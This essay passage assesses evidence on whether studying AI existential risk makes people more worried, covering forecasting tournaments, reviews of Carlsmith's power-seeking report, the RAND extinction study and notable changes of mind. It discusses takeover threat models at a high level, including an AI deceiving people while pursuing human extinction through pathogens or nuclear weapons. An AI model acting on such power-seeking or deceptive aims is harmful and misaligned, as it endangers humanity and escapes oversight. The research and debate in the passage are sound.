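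The concerned participants were just as unrepresentative. Open Philanthropy staff had recommended or approved them as people who could present the worried view clearly, so their 20% estimate is not typical of people who have studied AI risk. Their reluctance to move towards the superforecasters is also weak evidence against the superforecasters' arguments.

### How often adversaries change their minds

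Small changes of opinion are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. One said that people seldom change their minds but "just open them a little wider". About 34% of the scholars said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

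No scholar said that the results fitted the opponent's view better than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed enough, though they can't all have been right. Isch and colleagues point out that scholars whose theories did well may have been keener to reply. Everyone who answered had also finished or nearly finished a project, so the survey missed those who had given up on working with their opponents.

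Most of these scholars had run new experiments together. The people who debated AI risk had only arguments, one another's forecasts and the news. If opponents in psychology often keep their opinions after seeing fresh data, we should expect people arguing about the year 2100 to keep theirs, whether or not the case for AI risk is sound. The lack of movement in the AI project may therefore reveal more about how people argue than about the quality of the arguments. (The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters well known, is an author of both studies.)

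### The superforecasters' review of Carlsmith

In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on whether AI systems that seek power are an existential risk. He divided the case into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them. Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have another group of superforecasters review the report and make their own estimates. They finished in May 2023.

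| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI of the relevant kind is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to make safe than to make attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
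| That counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' figures for the separate premises multiply to 0.2%, not 1%. A group's medians for each premise don't have to multiply to its overall median, but people may also underestimate the overall probability when they judge a long chain of premises one at a time.

The superforecasters found Carlsmith's first three premises more plausible than he did, and the last three much less plausible. Their combined probability for the first three was 42%, compared with his 21%, and for the last three it was 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They accepted the early steps and disagreed with the later ones, unlike the doubters in Trammell's model, who reject an early argument and never hear the later ones. The superforecasters mostly expected people to notice and contain dangerous systems before losing control to them.

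Differing values also explain part of the gap. The superforecasters thought a permanent loss of human control would more likely than not fall short of an existential catastrophe. A good forecasting record doesn't qualify someone to judge that. As in the adversarial collaboration, they were more worried when they considered a longer period. They gave a 6% chance that AGI, if developed by 2070, would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

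Carlsmith, who had by then raised his own estimate to over 10%, did not lower it much in response. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people saw less risk than he did. He did become somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning. He would have become more confident if the superforecasters had agreed with him, so to be consistent he had to become at least a little less confident when they didn't.

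These reviewers are better evidence than the eleven sceptics about how superforecasters react to the case for AI risk, because Good Judgment offered people with strong forecasting records and not people known to be doubtful. (Carlsmith's report also had other invited reviewers, whom nobody chose for their forecasting records.)

### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Of the four questions about AI, three were about scores on standard tests of language models. The fourth was about when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical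 Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that level in July 2025, but the median expert had expected it in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

| What happened | Probability that experts gave it | Probability that superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
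| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably explains most of them. If the four are counted as a single result, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The experts were further off on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in the technologies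 they follow, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

Superforecasters did poorly on more recent questions about AI too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

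"Better" is relative here. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the kind that carries a $1 million Millennium Prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so his conclusion fits his earlier view, though he also judges his own forecasts to have been too slow. Some other forecasts were closer. Epoch AI, a research group, examined a survey about AI progress in 2025 and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, while the actual score was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast for a test of cybersecurity skills was 20 points too low.

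### From progress to catastrophe

The evidence that the experts' estimates of catastrophe also deserve more trust is indirect, because a person can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics already gave a 90% chance of very powerful AI by 2100. If all of their 0.12% chance of catastrophe comes from futures with such AI, they put the chance of catastrophe in those futures at about 0.13%. Raising the 90% to 100% would therefore raise their overall estimate only to 0.13%. In the Carlsmith review, certainty about the first premise would likewise move the superforecasters only from 1% to 1.25%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do and how people would respond, and mathematics test scores don't measure either.

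People who study the subject disagree about whether fast progress is a bad sign. The institute asked the 22 participants how they would react if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said they would become more worried about existential catastrophe, and eight said they would become less worried, since people might have learned to control an AI that useful. The other four said they wouldn't change their estimates.

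In the tournament, the correlation between people's short-range accuracy and their opinions about long-range risk was also close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently worried or calm. However, that comparison used questions about energy and weapons as well as AI, so it might have missed a pattern among people who were good at forecasting AI in particular.

The superforecasters' mistakes still count against them in two ways. First, many of the sceptics assumed that the world changes slowly, and AI has now contradicted that assumption several times. It has held up better for the economy, where most forecasters expected little effect on growth and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Second, the sceptics expected most of the harm from AI to come after 2100. They gave a 7.6% chance of serious harm before then and another 12% in the following century.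 If AI is developing decades faster than they assumed, some of that 12% belongs in this century, and people will have less time to make the systems safe.

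## People brought to the question by a commission or a job

Some people have studied AI risk because an organisation asked them to, or because it came up in their work. Outside experiments, this is the nearest thing to assigning people to study the question. But these people weren't chosen at random, so it matters who picked them and what they already believed.

### A panel of AI researchers in 2008 and 2009

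In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on AI's long-term future, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Dietterich, Ng and the two chairs. They were prominent AI researchers, and nobody seems to have picked them for their opinions about catastrophe.

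The members corresponded by email and phone for several months, and 19 of them met for two days in February 2009. AAAI had asked them to address the "myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". Only one of the three subgroups dealt with extreme long-term outcomes. The other two worked on nearer-term problems and on law and ethics.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about a large-scale loss of control. A subgroup of the panel suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

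This result counts against the idea that studying the question reliably causes concern. But people who have spent their careers building AI are unlikely to start out expecting a disaster, and nobody recorded the members' opinions beforehand. Horvitz and Selman's interim report also gives hardly any of the reasoning behind the panel's conclusion and traces the worries mainly to the public, futurists and science fiction, so a reader can't tell how closely the subgroup examined the best arguments for the risk.

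One possible reason for the panel's calm was the pace of AI, which the interim report said researchers found somewhat disappointing. Selman wrote in *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, that five years after the panel the mood had shifted among "a good fraction of AI researchers", mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear.

### A sceptical team at RAND

Michael Vermeer is a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that he himself proposed studying whether AI could cause human extinction, and that he worked on the project with an engineer and a mathematician. RAND published their study in 2025.

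All three began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tested this against three possible means of killing everyone.

The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species. But a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone if the AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

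Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it. The AI would need to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep running after society collapsed. He opposes halting AI development but supports safety research.

The three sceptics therefore ended up slightly less sceptical than their hypothesis. That is mild evidence for a learning effect, but the hypothesis was so strong that a single good scenario could refute it. Someone can accept that extinction is possible and still think the chance is one in a million, and Vermeer's article gives no probability. The team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the two sides disagreed most about what goals an AI would have,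 which the RAND study did not address.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objected that the means of killing hardly matter once humans have lost control. An AI in charge could order some people to kill the others, and it would have billions of years to finish. This is a fair criticism of the parts of the RAND study that count on survivors hiding or rebuilding, but it doesn't show how likely humans are to lose control.

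### Experts nominated by governments

Governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel. These nominees may resemble an assigned group, but the report can't show what they believed before they began or after months of reviewing drafts. They gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had full discretion over the content. According to its disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual involved.

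The reports describe disagreement among experts and don't try to settle it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the overall likelihood of extreme failures of control "highly contentious". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that some experts considered a loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some gave it a modest probability but thought it would be severe enough to deserve attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) again found that expert opinion "varies greatly", and traced the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will use them.

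A statement that experts disagree is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because it could easily be true whether the risk was large or small. The practical advice is more informative. The 2009 subgroup wanted to reassure the public, while Bengio and colleagues wrote that managing a possible loss of control could require substantial preparation. Their senior advisers included Hinton and Russell, who are worried, but also Narayanan and Dietterich, who have criticised some of the evidence for concern. The change in advice since 2009 could reflect the different people involved as well as progress in AI.

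### The invited reviewers of Carlsmith's report

Carlsmith wrote his report as part of his job, but his employer, Open Philanthropy, had already made AI risk a priority. Open Philanthropy then asked outsiders to review the report and give their own probabilities. It invited some because it expected them to disagree in one direction or the other, and others to see how thoughtful people with different backgrounds would react. A few more came through the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Few of the reviewers were mainstream machine learning researchers.

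Twelve reviewers allowed Open Philanthropy to publish their numbers.

| Reviewer | Powerful AI feasible by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 | Part of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | Doubts that AI would seek power or keep it permanently |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99% | Under 0.001% | Thinks human misuse of AI might provide early warnings |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | Thinks it may be easy to train AI not to seek power |
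| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | Expects competition and new tools to keep bad systems in check |
| David Wallace | 10% | 2% | Thinks building such AI may require understanding its goals |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% | Expects early failures to lead to corrections |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | Somewhat more hopeful about avoiding serious failures |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 9% | Thinks biases will affect decisions to release AI |
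| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 12% | Wants more attention to safe AIs opposing unsafe ones |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% | Expects AI to be harder to make safe |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | Expects powerful AI soon and a poor response to it |
| Nate Soares | 85% | Over 77% | Expects incompetence even if the problem is fairly easy |

The reviewers' median estimate is just under 3% and their average is about 17%. Neither figure shows what a typical person would conclude after reading the report, since Open Philanthropy chose some reviewers for their known disagreement. Soares, for example, was already at MIRI. The reviewers also gave no estimates before reading the report, so the figures don't show whether it changed their views.

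The table is more useful for showing where they disagree. Soares's estimate is nearly four million times Thorstad's, although the two gave similar answers on whether powerful AI is feasible. They differ mainly about what would happen after it was built, as did the superforecasters who later reviewed the report.

The way reviewers combine their answers also affects their estimates. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel wrote that he was surprised his answers multiplied to only 0.4%, since he would have guessed a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65% because he distrusted multiplying so many steps. One reader laughed at Thorstad's figure. Another replied that very low probabilities aren't wrong in principle, but agreed that some of the numbers looked ridiculous.

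### Karnofsky's two changes of mind

Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In June 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that he didn't see MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, as a strong opportunity for donors. He added that he was open to changing his mind "in either direction".

People were asking him whether to donate to the institute, but he studied its arguments mostly in his own time. At first, studying them made him more critical. He came to think its staff wrongly assumed future AI would be an "agent", which acts in the world to achieve goals, when it might be a "tool", which gives people information and leaves the decisions to them. None of the supporters he spoke to had a good answer.

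In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) said that the institute's claims were wrong and poorly argued, and that its work might make a catastrophe more likely. He included a comment from its director, Luke Muehlhauser, who generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered in clear writing. Anyone who stopped following Karnofsky in 2012 would have concluded that close study had made him less convinced.

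His second change of mind took about three years. In the longer write-up accompanying his 2016 Open Philanthropy post, he says the main cause was learning that AI experts had no strong hidden rebuttal. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues mostly ignored the subject, or feared seeming unserious, without necessarily having concrete objections.

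Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack *Superintelligence*, but when it came out, Russell agreed that there was a problem, and none of the critics Karnofsky read used his argument about tools. Reports from a 2015 conference on AI safety convinced him that his guess about hidden rebuttals had been wrong. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced in 2016 that Open Philanthropy would place a larger "bet" on this cause that year than on its other focus areas.

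Karnofsky's change of mind is well documented, but it owed much to other people's reactions. Someone who has already taken Russell's opinion into account would partly double-count it by also giving Karnofsky's full weight. Karnofsky also grew more positive about the effective altruism community during those years, and says this made him readier to trust its arguments. A sceptic could reasonably see that as social influence, though a believer could answer that he had learned who was reliable. Karnofsky wrote that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

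Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results) also played a part. It made agents look easier to build than he had assumed, and made AI systems look harder to inspect. This was new evidence against his objection, and other people can check it.

### Bengio, Hinton and the arrival of ChatGPT

Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. Bengio and Hinton both became publicly concerned about catastrophe in 2023, after decades in the field. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers. He said he had once thought AI smarter than people was decades away, but no longer thought so.

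Bengio gives a similar account in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He writes that before ChatGPT, he and most other AI researchers did not expect such capabilities for decades. His main argument for concern is that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI more capable than humans behaves as its developers intend. Given the stakes, he thinks people should have very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about.

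None of that argument depends on ChatGPT. Alan Turing and other founders of computing worried about losing control of machines long before it existed. The new systems seem to have made a distant problem urgent for Bengio and Hinton. Bengio writes that he learned a lot more about AI safety in the year after his public warnings. Some of his study therefore came after his concern, as self-selection predicts.

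New evidence about AI's abilities should change some unconcerned people's minds more than others', depending on why they were unconcerned. Wallace, in the table of reviewers, put the chance of powerful AI by 2070 at only 10%. If he became certain of it and kept his other answers, his estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 2% to about 17%. The anonymous computer scientist was already almost certain that powerful AI was feasible, so the same news would barely change that reviewer's estimate.

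New evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the same news reached LeCun and thousands of other researchers, and the AI Impacts surveys found no rise in the typical researcher's estimate. Bengio and Hinton may have thought harder about what the news meant, or they may just be two of the people it affected most.

### People who became less worried

Changes of mind in the other direction are harder to find, but Alexander Turner's is a clear example. In 2021, he and his colleagues published theorems about when the best strategy for achieving a goal involves gaining power. People worried about AI often cited the theorems as support for instrumental convergence. Turner later concluded that theorems about the best possible strategies reveal little about the AI systems people actually train, which don't necessarily follow them. In a 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he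 also rejected several other common arguments, though he still thought AI could be dangerous.

Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to work of this kind, including the theorems by Turner and his colleagues and a model that Soares co-wrote. Thorstad was already a sceptic when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, so he is not a convert. But he kept studying the question and published his objections, which are more useful than his very low estimate of the risk because anyone can check them.

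Other people lowered their estimates without finding a flaw in the arguments. The three concerned forecasters in the adversarial collaboration who cited the public response to GPT-4 could still believe that the arguments were sound and that the warnings had begun to work.

### How to count converts

A change of mind is better evidence when the earlier opinion is on record, since converts may exaggerate how doubtful they used to be. It is also better evidence when the person had something to lose by changing and when other people can check the reasons. Karnofsky had to withdraw a public criticism, and Turner had to disown the usual interpretation of his own research. Hinton gave up a job, but he was 75 and his reputation was secure, so he probably had less to lose.

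A list of famous converts is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that 1,000 researchers examine AI risk, and that 100 become more worried, 100 become less worried, and 800 don't change their minds. If half of the newly worried announce it but only 5% of the newly reassured do, the public will hear from 50 people who became more worried and 5 who became less worried. Study would seem to cause concern ten times as often as it relieves it, even though it did each equally often. People who studied the question and remained unconcerned would hardly appear at all, since few of them would write about it.

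A fairer count would start from a list made before anyone on it changed their mind. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are one such list, and two of them became worried. Three people are too few to support a conclusion, but the AAAI panel had 25 members, and their collective scepticism has been on record since 2009. A researcher could ask every surviving member what they think now, how much they have studied the question since, and what, if anything, changed their mind. That would include members who never thought their opinion worth announcing.
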